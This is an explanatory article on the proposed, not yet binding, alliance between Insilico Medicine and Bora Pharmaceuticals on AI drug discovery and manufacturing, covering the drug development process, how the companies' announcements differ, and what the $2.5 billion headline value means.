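# The Insilico Medicine and Bora Pharmaceuticals alliance for AI drug discovery and development

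## Who are Insilico and Bora, and which part of making a drug does each do?

On July 14, 2026 (July 15 in Asia), Insilico Medicine and Bora Pharmaceuticals announced an alliance to discover, develop and manufacture drugs using artificial intelligence (AI). Insilico, whose shares trade in Hong Kong, uses AI to design new drugs. Bora, a Taiwanese company, manufactures drugs, many of them for other companies. The companies say the alliance could be worth more than $2.5 billion, but its terms depend on contracts that, according to Insilico, they still have to discuss and sign.

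Insilico and Bora work near opposite ends of the process that turns an idea about a disease into a drug sold in pharmacies. A hypothetical once-a-day arthritis tablet helps show what each company does.

### From target to approval

Work on the tablet starts with a target, which is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. Researchers pick one that they have reason to think drives the disease and that a drug could plausibly bind to. Checking this choice takes a very long time, because nobody really knows whether blocking the protein helps people with arthritis until patients take the drug.

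Chemists then look for "hits", molecules with measurable activity against the target, according to Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). They modify the hits to make them stronger, more selective (so that they leave other proteins alone) and better at reaching the right tissue and staying there. The improved versions are called "leads". Chemists refine the leads until they have one molecule, the preclinical candidate (PCC), which goes on to the safety studies required before any human trial. Insilico lists manufacturability alongside efficacy and safety among the things chemists refine for at this last step, so in principle someone is already considering how the drug will be manufactured.

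Insilico says it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to get from target discovery to a preclinical candidate (PCC). It estimated the time for traditional methods at 2.5 to 4 years in the July 2026 alliance announcement, but at 4.5 years the following month, so it is hard to tell how much time Insilico saves.

The PCC then goes through tests in cells and animals. If the results look acceptable, the company files an investigational new drug application, or IND, and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether people may take the drug. Three phases of trials follow:

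- Phase 1 tests safety and dose in healthy volunteers or patients, and tracks how the body absorbs and clears the drug.
- Phase 2 gives it to a limited number of patients, to look for side effects and a first indication that it works.
- Phase 3 gives it to many more patients, usually at many sites, to produce enough data for a regulator to judge.

If phase 3 succeeds, the company applies for approval to sell the tablet.

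Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and sells data to the drug industry. The median was 8.9 years in 2024, according to Brian O'Dwyer, an IQVIA executive, in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Even if software could find the arthritis molecule overnight, the tablet would still face about a decade of trials.

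It would also probably fail. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter phase 1 ever win approval, by the figure in a 2026 review, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. For products still in preclinical research the chance is below 1%, according to the 2025 paper *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*. (Both take their rates from earlier analyses, so these are long-run averages and not a reading of today's drugs.)

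### From powder to pharmacy

A second line of work runs alongside the first, and people outside the industry tend to forget it. Somebody has to make the tablet.

At the PCC stage, the drug is a small amount of powder from a laboratory. Formulation turns that powder into something a patient can take. For a tablet, formulators choose the other ingredients and the physical form of the drug so that the tablet holds together, dissolves at the right speed in the gut and stays stable on a shelf. Early trials may use a crude version, such as a plain capsule, while the formulators work on the final one.

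Scale-up means making the same thing in much larger batches, which causes problems that are hard to predict from the small batch. A large vessel sheds heat more slowly than a flask, and a powder that mixed evenly in a small blender may separate in a big one. Bora made 440 million doses in the third quarter of 2026 and handles about 110 different molecules a quarter, according to Bora Pharmaceuticals' *Bora Group 3Q26* (2026). That is an average of roughly 4 million doses per molecule in three months.

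The large batches often come from a different plant, sometimes one owned by another company. Moving the recipe, machine settings and test methods to the new site is called technology transfer. Staff there must then show that they get the same product. Before commercial sale, they make a series of full-size batches to prove that the process gives consistent results.

The industry calls the science and paperwork behind all of this CMC, short for chemistry, manufacturing and controls. The CMC section of a drug application shows that the company can make the drug consistently and to standard. A regulator can reject a drug that works well in patients because its CMC section is inadequate.

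Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of legally enforced quality rules for the plant where a drug is made, and inspectors check compliance on site. Bora reported in *Bora Group Posts Record 2Q26 Revenue and Strong Profits as Margins expand* (2026) that the FDA had sent observations about one of the filling lines at its injectables plant in Maryland after an audit in the second quarter of 2026. It told investors to expect manufacturing delays there. Upgrades were still under way in November.

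Once the arthritis tablet is approved, production becomes routine, which mostly means making the same tablet repeatedly and testing every batch. This can continue for years. One contract that Bora signed in 2026 for its plant in Maple Grove, Minnesota, runs for ten years, apparently with an option for two more.

### Insilico's part

Alex Zhavoronkov founded Insilico in 2014, and the company listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on December 30, 2025. It handles the work from choosing a target through early trials, using a set of software tools it calls Pharma.AI. By August 2026 it had named 33 preclinical candidates. None has reached the market. The most advanced is rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Insilico started a phase 3 trial of the drug in China in July 2026.

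Insilico has no drug of its own to sell, so it earns its money from other companies. It licenses out drug candidates it has designed, rents out its software, and looks for drugs in research collaborations, either with a partner or on the partner's behalf. In some of these collaborations, it keeps no rights to the result.

Insilico makes most of its money from discovering drugs with its own software, rather than from selling the software. In the first half of 2026, licensing and research collaborations brought in 97% of its revenue, while software brought in $2.7 million, or 2.5%. Total revenue was $106.3 million, nearly four times that of the first half of 2025, and Insilico went from a loss of $19.2 million to a net profit of $35.5 million.

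The profit may also be a poor guide to future results. Insilico attributes the growth mainly to upfront payments, which partners owe on signing regardless of what happens later, and it warns investors that it has no "clear visibility on future revenue generation". Its March 2026 agreement with the American drug company Eli Lilly includes an upfront payment of $115 million. That is more than Insilico's revenue for the half year, so at least part of it must fall outside those accounts. Results for a half year without a deal of that size would be very different.

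Insilico also paid outside contractors $24.4 million of the $49.3 million it spent on research and development in those six months. Some of these contractors run laboratory studies and trials, while others are contract development and manufacturing organisations (CDMOs), which develop and make drugs for other companies. Insilico does not break the sum down further, but it was clearly hiring companies in Bora's industry before it partnered with Bora.

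### Bora's part

Bora is a CDMO, but contract work makes up less than half of its business. It also sells its own medicines, mainly in the United States through Upsher-Smith, a subsidiary it bought in 2024. Bora calls this combination its "dual engine". Bobby Sheng, its chairman and chief executive, founded the company in 2007. Bora Pharmaceuticals' July investor factsheet, *Dual Engine, Three Platforms, One Bora* (2026), lists 2,300 employees and 11 facilities: six in Taiwan, four in the United States and one in Canada.

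Bora's revenue for 2025, the latest full year, was NT$19,014 million, up 9% on 2024, according to Bora Pharmaceuticals' *Bora Delivers Highest Operating Cash Flow Margin Since 2020* (2026). The factsheet converts this to $634 million, but at the exchange rate printed on the same sheet it would be about $604 million. Bora's own medicines made up 60% of revenue, and contract work for outside customers made up 39%. Its plants also did about NT$3.1 billion of work for Bora itself, which the total excludes. More recently, Bora has added a third business, in consumer health products, and in the third quarter of 2026 it reported record revenue of NT$6,453 million.

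Of the steps in making the arthritis tablet, Bora's services cover formulation, trial supplies, scale-up, routine production and packaging. The two companies' products fit together fairly well because Insilico designs most of its drugs to be swallowed, and about 86% of Bora's contract revenue in early 2026 came from non-sterile products, which include tablets and capsules.

Bora's list of services covers making tablets but doesn't mention chemical synthesis of the active ingredient, so a third company would probably have to supply the powder for a pill. Bora also usually takes on drugs at a later stage than the newly chosen PCCs that Insilico mostly produces. Of the external contracts Bora won in 2025, 89% by value were for commercial-stage products. Contracts from the first nine months of 2026 should bring 24 new molecules into its plants, but only five are novel drugs, at stages from preclinical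 work to registration.

According to Chung (2026), in *Insilico Medicine and Bora Pharmaceuticals Launch Strategic Alliance*, Insilico handles target identification and molecular design, while Bora handles process development, clinical manufacturing and commercial supply. This division doesn't specify who would run or pay for the ten years of trials in between. Insilico runs some trials itself, with contractors, and leaves others to the companies that license its drugs.

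### The handover

The companies present the alliance as a way to connect their two lines of work. Sheng argued in the announcement by Bora Pharmaceuticals (2026) that the industry has made great progress in applying AI to discovery, and that formulation and manufacturing come next. Bora wants to use Insilico's software in its formulation, CMC, scale-up and quality work, and expects this to speed up development and reduce the number of failed batches.

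Some knowledge about a molecule is arguably lost when it passes from discovery to formulation. By the time a discovery team settles on a preclinical candidate (PCC), it knows a lot that no specification records, such as which closely related compounds did not dissolve or which sample degraded in light. The formulators may work for another company and start months later, with a sample and a file of documents. They will have to rediscover some of what they need. Neither company's announcement quantifies this loss, which would be hard to measure.

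The best public evidence comes from the end of the process, when the FDA decides whether to approve a drug. If it declines, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. In July 2025 the agency published 202 such letters from 2020 to 2024. *FDA's CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (Pharma Manufacturing, 2025) counted 150 letters, or 74%, that raised problems with manufacturing or quality. Two cases look very much like failures to pass on information. With Eli Lilly's eczema drug Ebglyss, the FDA doubted that the commercial material matched what patients had received in the trials. With Gilead's HIV drug Sunlenca, it was concerned that the solution would damage the glass vials, and noted that glass particles had already turned up in the clinical batches.

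The 74% overstates the problem, though, if read as the share of all failures. Those letters all concerned drugs that the FDA later approved, so the count excludes drugs that never worked. The consultancy RSM, which reviewed more than 300 letters, found that the reasons for rejection differ notably between products that later won approval and those that have not. Most drugs fail long before they could receive such a letter.

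Many of the letters also have nothing to do with what a discovery team knew. Of nine cases that analysts at the bank Jefferies picked out, at least four resulted from problems at a plant. This matters especially for CDMOs. Citeline's *Facility Deficiencies Drive Rising CRL Rates For CDER Biologics* describes an FDA analysis in which plant problems were the most common deficiency in rejections of biologics (drugs made in living cells). The analysis attributed part of the recent rise to how the agency inspects contract plants that make several products.

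The clearest figures on time are for the gaps between trials, which grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). O'Dwyer blames late decisions, misaligned resources and "readiness gaps", though IQVIA sells the kind of coordination that the article recommends. Manufacturing could well be one of those gaps, since a trial can't start without a supply of the drug, but O'Dwyer doesn't single it out. Bora expects its recent contract wins to turn into commercial revenue over three to five years, which shows how long the manufacturing side can take.

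There are several gaps between molecule design and manufacturing, and software that links the two would help with some more than others. If the chemists choosing the arthritis molecule could see how each option would behave in a tablet press, they might avoid a bad one years earlier. The software would not help with a filling line that has just failed an inspection.

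## What did the companies announce, and what is binding?

The companies have announced that they intend to work together, but nothing they have published obliges either of them to do so. Insilico Medicine calls the alliance "proposed" and says it is subject to definitive agreements (the binding contracts that fix the terms of a deal). Bora Pharmaceuticals (2026) left that condition out of its announcement, as did some of the press.

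The companies released several versions of the news within hours. Insilico Medicine (2026) issued its English release at 8 p.m. US Eastern time on July 14 (8 a.m. on July 15 in Taipei). On July 15 it also issued a Chinese release and made a short filing with the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Bora published its own release. According to Chung, the announcement fell on the opening day of BIO Asia–Taiwan 2026, a biotechnology trade fair. A fair gives companies a reason to announce on a particular day, whether or not the contracts are ready.

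### What the alliance would cover

In its English release, Insilico describes four kinds of work:

- The companies would look for drugs against several targets. Insilico would supply research strategies and AI tools, and Bora would help develop and make whatever came out.
- Over time, they would "explore" AI and automation in planning development, optimising processes, preparing for manufacture and running quality systems.
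- They would use Insilico's AI to make manufacturing, supply chain, distribution and corporate operations more efficient (presumably Bora's).
- Insilico would help Bora's staff around the world learn to use AI.

Staff courses and office software could start almost at once because they need little money and no regulatory approval. Insilico had 333 employees and consultants at the end of June, according to Insilico Medicine's *Interim Report 2026* (2026), so it would be teaching a company about seven times its size, but this is a scheduling problem. Drug discovery is much slower. At Insilico's average pace, a programme that began on the day of the announcement would produce a preclinical candidate between July 2027 and January 2028. The alliance could therefore be visibly active for a long time without producing a drug.

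The manufacturing work is the vaguest of the four. Insilico commits only to exploring it and names no product for it. In the interim report, it describes Pharma.AI as software for finding targets, designing molecules, predicting and improving clinical trials, and drafting documents, and does not mention running a plant. A Taiwanese news report by 康 (2026), *台灣保瑞藥業攜手英矽智慧 攻 AI 藥品製造潛值 25 億美元*, names PandaOmics and Chemistry42 as the tools the companies would apply to manufacturing. But these are Insilico's tools for picking targets and designing molecules, and as 康 points out, manufacturing models have to handle quite different data, such as reactor temperatures, batch settings and variation in raw materials. The companies would probably have to build new tools or heavily adapt these.

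### Where the versions differ

The three English texts overlap less than one would expect of announcements about the same alliance:

| | Insilico Medicine, release | Insilico Medicine, Hong Kong filing | Bora Pharmaceuticals, release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery against several targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI in process development, manufacturing and quality | Yes, to explore over time | As a general aim | Yes, as the main theme |
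| AI in supply chain, distribution and corporate operations | Yes | No | No |
| AI training for Bora's staff | Yes | No | No |
| Definitive agreements still to come | Yes | Yes | No |

The most important difference is in the last row. Bora writes of what the alliance "aims" to do and what will follow "if successful", but that "if" is about whether the work succeeds, whereas Insilico's condition is about whether there will be a contract for the work. Someone who read only Bora's release would reasonably conclude that the alliance was already in force. Bora also writes that using Insilico's technology in the manufacturing process "will lead to" faster development and fewer failed batches, which Insilico does not promise.

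The two releases also differ on whom the alliance is for. In Bora's, it benefits the companies that hire Bora to make drugs, and Sheng wants Bora to lead the industry in "AI-integrated CDMO services". In Insilico's, Sheng describes Bora's evolution from a development and manufacturing partner into "a broader drug innovation ecosystem" and looks forward to selling "high-value proprietary assets", meaning drugs that belong to the partners rather than to a customer. Bora's release also mentions the proprietary assets, but further down. Bora published its version on the website of its contract business, which probably explains most of the difference. The two aims are compatible in principle, but they would need different contracts and very different amounts of money.

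It is unclear whether the companies signed anything. Insilico's English title says they "announce" an alliance, while its Chinese title, Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能与保瑞药业签署战略合作，共同推进人工智能驱动的药物研发* (2026), says they signed (签署) a strategic cooperation. The titles could both be accurate, because companies often sign a short framework document at a public event and leave the real contracts for later, and Chinese business news routinely calls this signing a cooperation. However, neither English release describes such a document.

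Pharmaceutical Executive's *Insilico Medicine Enters $2.5 Billion Alliance with Bora Pharmaceuticals* (2026) says that the companies have yet to finalise the definitive agreements, although its title suggests a firm deal. MedTech World's title, *Insilico Medicine and Bora Pharmaceuticals sign strategic partnership*, is similarly firm and uses the stronger verb "sign". Chung also reports that further details await future agreements, but 康 does not mention this.

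### A first focus on neurological disease

Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA) published the most specific report about the drugs themselves. *保瑞攜手英矽智能推AI藥物研發 初期聚焦神經疾病布局* (2026), published on the afternoon of July 15, reported that the partners would focus first on neurological disease and build a platform for investing in new drugs. Neither point appears in the English releases.

CNA attributes the announcement of the alliance to Bora, so the detail probably came from Bora, perhaps in a Chinese statement or at a briefing. It is decent evidence of what Bora had in mind in July, but weaker evidence of what the partners will do, because a disease area is the kind of term the definitive agreements would settle.

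The focus is plausible because Insilico already has several neurology projects. According to the interim report, it is working with the Korean company SK Biopharmaceuticals on neuroimmune disorders of the central nervous system, with Tenacia Biotechnology on several possible targets in the same system, and with Hygtia Therapeutics on a drug for Parkinson's disease. Two days before announcing the Bora alliance, it also announced a neurology collaboration with China Medical System, a drug company listed in Hong Kong and Singapore.

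Bora may also have to choose from targets that Insilico's other four partners haven't taken, because a company that pays for work on a target generally doesn't want the same supplier working on it for a rival. Outsiders can't tell how serious this constraint is because they don't know how many good targets Insilico has in reserve.

The "investment platform" is harder to interpret. It might be a fund or a jointly owned company that holds the drug candidates, or the term could simply mean that Bora will pay for some programmes. Insilico said in its interim report that it had no detailed plans for material investments as of June 30, two weeks before the announcement, so any money for the platform seems more likely to come from Bora or outside investors.

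### What the Hong Kong filing tells investors

Insilico labelled its filing a "voluntary announcement", which is one that a company makes without citing a duty to disclose. Companies listed in Hong Kong must mainly disclose inside information (facts likely to move the share price materially if investors knew them) and transactions that are above a certain size or involve people connected to the company. Insilico says it published the filing to inform shareholders and potential investors about "the latest business updates".

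The wording of the filing, rather than its label, distinguishes a contract from an intention. Insilico used the same label on July 13 for its deal with China Medical System, and that deal has terms.

In Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能与康哲药业达成一项中枢神经系统领域的药物研发新合作* (2026), the board announces that the group has reached a new cooperation with China Medical System. Under the terms of the agreement, Insilico may receive up to 1.2 billion yuan in milestone payments (money that a partner owes only if a programme reaches a stated stage) and a share of net sales. Pharmaceutical Executive puts the deal at $177 million. In the Bora filing, two days later, the board tells shareholders that Insilico "has announced" an alliance. The filing reports the announcement itself, without referring to the terms of an existing agreement or giving a sum that Insilico stands to receive.

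The warnings at the end of the Bora filing are less informative. Insilico cautions that its predictions may not come true and that shareholders shouldn't rely on them too heavily, but it printed the same caution in its announcement of the China Medical System deal. The stock exchange's refusal to take responsibility for the contents is also standard, though it does mean that the exchange hasn't vouched for the $2.5 billion.

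### What a framework usually binds

Before they write full contracts, drug companies often agree on a short preliminary document, such as a term sheet, a memorandum of understanding or a framework agreement. The commercial terms are usually not binding, but the document typically obliges each side to keep the other's information confidential. It may also oblige them to negotiate only with each other for a few months, and specify which country's law applies. Otherwise, either side can normally end the talks without owing anything.

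If Insilico and Bora signed something in July, it was probably a document of this kind, so they may have some obligations to each other that the public can't see. But nothing in the published texts requires Bora to pay for any research programme, or Insilico to deliver a molecule or send any manufacturing to Bora's plants.

Insilico refers to definitive "agreements", plural, and the alliance would plausibly need several. A research contract would have to specify who owns the molecules. An ordinary service contract, which lawyers can draft fairly quickly, could cover software and training. Manufacturing a drug for trials needs a supply contract and a quality agreement that divides GMP responsibilities between the two companies. Some of these agreements could go ahead while others stall, so the companies may carry out only part of the alliance. If they announce that they have signed "an agreement",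 readers will need to know which one to tell what it covers.

### What the companies have not disclosed

It is unclear who would pay whom. In most of the work Insilico describes, it would provide a service to Bora, which suggests that Bora would pay. But developing and manufacturing drugs is also a service, and Insilico already pays outside contractors for it. In its interim report, Insilico gives sums that it is "eligible to receive" from its deals with Eli Lilly, Hygtia and SK, but for Bora it has published only a potential value for the whole collaboration, without saying who would receive it. Neither company has mentioned an upfront payment, milestone payments or royalties. 康 writes that the alliance could reach $2.5 billion if it meets all its milestones, which is how most drug deals work, but neither company's release refers to milestones.

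It is also unclear who would own the molecules. Sheng's remark about proprietary assets suggests that Bora wants full or partial ownership of some assets. The companies haven't said whether Bora would share the rights with Insilico or hold them all, or whether the alliance might include any of the 31 preclinical candidates that Insilico had named by the time of the announcement.

Data may be the more awkward subject. Insilico says in the interim report that data from its collaborations improves Pharma.AI. To be useful in Bora's plants, the software would need records of how real batches went, and many of Bora's batches belong to other drug companies. Their contracts may well limit what Bora can share. Neither Insilico nor Bora has said whether Insilico could train its models on such records or then sell the improved models to Bora's competitors.

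The announcement has no exclusivity terms, so Insilico may be free to offer the same help to other contract manufacturers, and Bora may be free to buy its AI elsewhere. Insilico has not promised that Bora will manufacture any particular drug, not even rentosertib, the one closest to needing commercial supply. The companies haven't given a date for signing the definitive agreements, a number of targets or a deadline for a first candidate, and Insilico says it expects the scope and scale of the collaboration to change as it progresses.

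Some of this secrecy is normal. Companies hide their targets from competitors, and Insilico lists two of its own programmes only as "Target Y" and "Target Z". Disclosing no payment terms at all is more unusual for a deal of this advertised size. For its deal with SK, which has almost the same headline value, Insilico disclosed up to $18 million in upfront and near-term milestone payments, followed by single-digit royalties. For its deal with the Japanese company Takeda, it disclosed about $60 million in initiation fees, near-term payments and milestones. The simplest explanation is that Insilico and Bora had not yet agreed terms in July.

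### Since July 2026

The business review in Insilico's interim report, a month later, doesn't mention Bora. The report covers the six months to June 30, but the review runs to August 14 and includes company news from July, such as the Takeda deal and a collaboration with Tencent Health.

The totals also make it almost certain that Insilico did not count the alliance as a contract. Insilico puts the contract value of the deals it announced in 2026, up to August 14, at about $7.3 billion. Seven of its partnerships have published values: Lilly ($2.75 billion), SK ($2.5 billion), Servier ($888 million), Takeda ($600 million), China Medical System ($177 million), Qilu Pharmaceutical ($120 million, according to Pharmaceutical Executive) and Hygtia ($66 million). These add up to $7.1 billion, and smaller deals could easily account for the rest. Adding Bora's $2.5 billion would bring the sum to $9.6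 billion.

Insilico also calls the SK deal its largest partnership to date with a company based in the Asia-Pacific region. The potential value it gives for SK is "exceeds US$2.5 billion", practically the same as for Bora, so the claim would be odd if Insilico saw the two as comparable. (This is weaker evidence than the total. The sentence describes a deal from June, and somebody may simply have copied it from the June announcement.)

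Insilico has continued to sign other contracts. Its shares rose on September 21 after it announced an agreement worth tens of millions of dollars to develop AI models for biology, according to Yicai Global's *Insilico Jumps After Signing Deal to Develop Biology AI Models* (2026). Because Insilico publicised a deal of that size, it would presumably also publicise a definitive agreement with Bora.

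No definitive agreement between Insilico and Bora had come to light by early December 2026, and the news coverage of the alliance dates from July. The companies may have signed one of the smaller contracts, for training or software, and not thought it worth a press release. News might also surface first in Taiwan, as the neurological focus did. The lack of news isn't a sign that the talks have failed, because less than five months have passed and the companies have several contracts to negotiate. At least one of these covers AI in drug manufacturing, where Insilico has little to copy from its earlier deals.

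## What does the $2.5 billion figure mean?

The $2.5 billion is an estimate of what the alliance could be worth if everything goes well. Neither company has promised to pay it. Drug companies routinely advertise their deals with totals like this, which they call "potential value" and the trade press sometimes calls "biobucks". Most of the money in these deals is due only if drugs succeed, and most drugs fail, so partners usually pay a small fraction of the total.

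The Bora figure is harder to interpret than most, because neither company has explained what it includes.

### How a deal gets its headline value

A typical deal starts with an upfront payment. Milestone payments follow as a drug advances, for example when it enters a trial, wins approval or reaches an annual sales target. Insilico Medicine received a milestone payment when its partner Stemline Therapeutics first gave a patient a cancer drug that Insilico had designed. The potential value is the upfront payment plus every milestone payment on every programme, so it is paid in full only if no drug fails.

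Many deals also include royalties, which are a percentage of the drug's sales. Companies usually leave these out of the total because nobody knows what the sales will be. On Insilico Medicine's August 26 results call (2026), Leah Liu, its head of capital markets, said royalties would come on top of the company's advertised totals. She said the royalty rates in most of its deals were between the high single digits and the mid-teens.

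Even for a signed contract, it can be unclear whether the total includes royalties. Ropes & Gray (2026), the law firm that advised SK Biopharmaceuticals on its deal with Insilico, appears to count them in the $2.5 billion total. Insilico says the same total consists of milestone payments.

Royalties can exceed all other payments if a drug sells well. An 8% royalty on sales of $1 billion a year brings in $80 million a year. In a little over six years, that would total $500 million, as much as many deals offer in milestones for one drug.

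### An invented example

Suppose a research alliance covers five programmes, each with a potential value of $500 million, for a total of $2.5 billion. The payments and probabilities below are invented and are not the terms of the Bora alliance. The last column shows each payment multiplied by the probability that it falls due.

| Event | Payment per programme | Chance of getting this far | Expected payment |
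|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | $5 million | 100% | $5.0 million |
| Preclinical candidate chosen | $5 million | 60% | $3.0 million |
| IND cleared | $10 million | 45% | $4.5 million |
| Phase 2 begins | $30 million | 25% | $7.5 million |
| Phase 3 begins | $50 million | 8% | $4.0 million |
| Drug approved | $150 million | 4.5% | $6.75 million |
| Sales targets met | $250 million | 2% | $5.0 million |
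| **Total** | **$500 million** | | **$35.75 million** |

The expected total for all five programmes is about $179 million, or 7% of the $2.5 billion headline value. The probabilities used in this estimate are rough, but they fit the long-run average that about one in ten drugs entering trials wins approval.

The last two payments make up 80% of the headline value but only a third of the expected value. More than half of the expected value comes from the first four payments, which total a tenth of the headline value. The small early payments, which press releases tend to mention last, therefore matter most when valuing a deal like this.

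The average also makes the deal look better than it would usually turn out, because a few very good outcomes pull it up. If the five programmes succeed or fail independently, there is a 79% chance that none of them wins approval. Half the time, the partner would pay $115 million or less in total. The chance that it would ever owe the full $2.5 billion is about one in 300 million. (Real programmes aren't fully independent, especially if they rely on the same software or concern the same disease, so the true chance would be higher. But it can't be more than 2%, the chance that any single programme meets its sales targets.)

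These figures don't account for when the payments arrive. The biggest payments come last, and a dollar in 2042 is worth much less than a dollar today. If the six later payments arrive 1.5, 2.5, 4, 7, 12 and 16 years after signing, the expected total is worth about $108 million today, or just over 4% of the headline figure. This assumes a discount rate of 10% a year, which is fairly ordinary for a risky business.

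The example may also be too generous for drugs aimed at novel targets, the research Insilico most likes to talk about. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder, told investors on the August call that the historical chance of taking such a drug to approval is below 1%. If the chances in the last three rows were 2%, 1% and 0.5%, the expected total would be $119 million before discounting. This is a third less than in the original example, even though approval would be less than a quarter as likely.

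Negotiators can also raise the headline value at little expected cost, which lets both sides announce a larger deal. Suppose they add another $500 million to each programme, payable only if the drug becomes one of the best-selling in the world, and that each drug has a 1% chance of this. The headline doubles to $5 billion, but the expected total rises by only $25 million. The headline value is therefore a poor way to compare two deals, let alone to judge whether either is a good one.

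### What Insilico and Bora seem to mean

Insilico Medicine says that the collaboration could be worth more than $2.5 billion "if fully implemented". Presumably it means that the plan must also succeed, because the companies could carry out every part of it, from research programmes to staff training, and still earn very little if the drugs didn't work.

Bora Pharmaceuticals uses the number differently. It says a successful partnership would produce a repeatable model for advancing drug candidates and a "long-term growth platform" based on developing and selling proprietary drugs, "a result that could exceed a value of $2.5 billion". This sounds like the value of a business Bora hopes to own, rather than a sum one company would pay the other.

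Anyone with a copy of the contract could check a payment total by adding up the amounts in it, but the value of a business is a forecast that depends on assumptions about how many drugs reach the market, how well they sell and what they cost to develop. A single successful drug could be worth $2.5 billion to its owners even if neither partner ever made a milestone payment to the other.

Insilico's deal with Hygtia Therapeutics shows how a deal's stated payments can differ from its potential value. Each company holds half of the worldwide rights to a drug for Parkinson's disease, and Insilico can receive up to $66 million in upfront and milestone payments. That figure doesn't include the value of Insilico's half of the rights, which could be many times larger if the drug sold well. If Bora wants to share ownership of drugs with Insilico, their contract might look more like this one, with modest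 payments and most of the value in the drugs.

Much of the press, like 康, treated the figure as an ordinary deal total. Fierce Pharma's *Insilico signs on with CDMO Bora in $2.5B AI drug discovery deal* listed the alliance alongside Insilico's contracts with Eli Lilly, Takeda and SK, without noting that those contracts, unlike the alliance, have published terms. Silver, reporting for Reuters, kept Insilico's qualifier, "if fully implemented".

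If the figure describes payments from Bora to Insilico, it is very large for Bora. At the exchange rate on the day of the announcement, $2.5 billion was about NT$80 billion, more than four times Bora's 2025 revenue. It is also about 12 times the $210 million that Bora paid for its subsidiary Upsher-Smith, according to Fierce Pharma. The size makes this reading less plausible than it would be for a company as large as Lilly, but doesn't rule it out, because the largest milestone payments fall due only once a drug is selling well and its sales can cover them. Bora could probably afford the $179 million in the invented example, spread over more than a decade.

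The number may also have been influenced by Insilico's deal with SK, which was announced three weeks earlier, on June 22, and had nearly the same potential value. SK's chief executive, Donghoon Lee, called that deal a "scalable and repeatable growth platform", according to pharmaphorum's *Insilico and SK Bio forge $2.5bn AI neuroimmunity alliance*. In the Bora announcement, Sheng hoped to build a "scalable and repeatable model" and a "long-term growth platform". Whoever drafted the Bora announcement had probably read the SK one. That isn't enough to conclude that they reused the number too, but nothing the companies have published rules it out.

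### Insilico's other deals in 2026

Four of Insilico's contracts from 2026 account for most of the potential value it has advertised this year. Its interim report gives these figures:

| Partner | Potential value | Disclosed early money | Early money as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | About $2.75 billion | $115 million upfront | 4.2% |
| SK Biopharmaceuticals | Over $2.5 billion | Up to $18 million, upfront and near-term milestones | 0.7% |
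| Servier | Up to $888 million | Report gives only the total | – |
| Takeda | About $600 million | About $60 million in initiation fees, near-term payments and milestones | 10% |
| Bora | Could exceed $2.5 billion | None | – |

Only the Lilly figure is purely an upfront payment. Fierce Pharma describes SK's $18 million and Takeda's $60 million as money "up front", but both sums include payments for milestones that Insilico still has to reach. These are probably easy, such as choosing a candidate, but SK and Takeda won't owe that portion if the work stalls.

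The early payments in these deals are not closely related to the headline values. SK's deal has about four times the potential value of Takeda's but less than a third of the early money. Bora's $2.5 billion headline figure is compatible with early payments of up to $18 million, if it agreed to SK's proportions, or $250 million, if it agreed to Takeda's.

Part of the difference probably comes from what each partner is buying. Lilly received an exclusive worldwide licence to drugs that Insilico had already designed and was testing in preclinical studies, along with research on targets of Lilly's choice. SK is paying Insilico to find new drugs for neuroimmune disorders and will run late-stage development and sales itself, according to Ropes & Gray. An existing molecule is worth more at signing than a plan to look for one. The Bora alliance, as the companies describe it, is closer to SK's deal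 because they have named no existing molecule as part of it.

Insilico's deal totals are not unusually large for its market. Liu said that in the first half of 2026 Insilico accounted for about 7% of out-licensing deals from China and about 7% of their total value, which means its average deal was about the same size as the others. She called the sizes "pretty standard" and argued that Insilico's achievement was to sign such deals repeatedly, while most biotech companies do so once.

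On the same call, Liu repeated the $7.3 billion total for 2026, which cannot include Bora's $2.5 billion, and said that it came from nine deals. Insilico's executives did not mention Bora in their presentation. Zhavoronkov named 16 partners in his opening remarks, including several whose agreements have no published value, such as the cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering and the Chinese trials company Tigermed. He added "many others", so the list was not meant to be complete. Bora's omission is still surprising, because Insilico had announced the alliance only six weeks earlier, with a potential value close to that of its largest contract.

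One innocent explanation is that the contracts weren't ready. Zhavoronkov said a deal usually closes about nine months after a drug is shown to possible partners, or six if things go quickly. A manufacturing alliance may not follow the same timetable, but talks that began in earnest around July could easily run into 2027.

### How much money has arrived

Liu said that Insilico's 16 out-licensing and collaboration deals have a total potential value of $11 billion, and that the company had realised $308 million (2.8%) of this by June 30.

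The deals are too recent to show whether only about 3% of biobucks are eventually paid. Nine of the 16, with two-thirds of the total value, date from 2026. The $11 billion includes Takeda's $600 million deal, which Insilico announced in July, so that deal is very unlikely to have contributed to the sum received by the end of June.

Excluding the 2026 deals, the potential value is about $3.7 billion. If the whole $308 million came from the older deals, they have paid about 8% of that value. But some of the $308 million probably came from Lilly's upfront payment. If it includes all $115 million of that payment, the older deals have paid about 5%.

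Even the older deals are recent compared with the time it takes to develop a drug. Insilico's total goes back only to 2021, and the partnered drugs whose progress it highlights in the interim report, with Stemline, TaiGen Biotechnology and Hygtia, are in phase 1. In the invented example, a programme with no failures would have paid just 10% of its potential value by the start of phase 2, four years after signing. A company could therefore have received 5% to 8% whether its drugs are doing well or will mostly fail in phase 2, and the payments that would distinguish the two cases are still years away.

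For the 16 existing deals, the 2.8% is best read as a minimum. Partners rarely get milestone money back, so the share can only rise. (The figure for the company as a whole could still fall, because each large new deal adds far more to the potential value than to the money received.)

How far it will rise is much less certain. Liu described the remaining $10.6 billion as money still "to capture in future milestones". Insilico will probably never receive most of it, because it depends on drugs that will fail. If the 16 deals eventually paid the same 7% as the invented example, Insilico would receive a total of just under $800 million, including the $308 million it already has. A couple of successful drugs could push the total well above that, and royalties would add to it.

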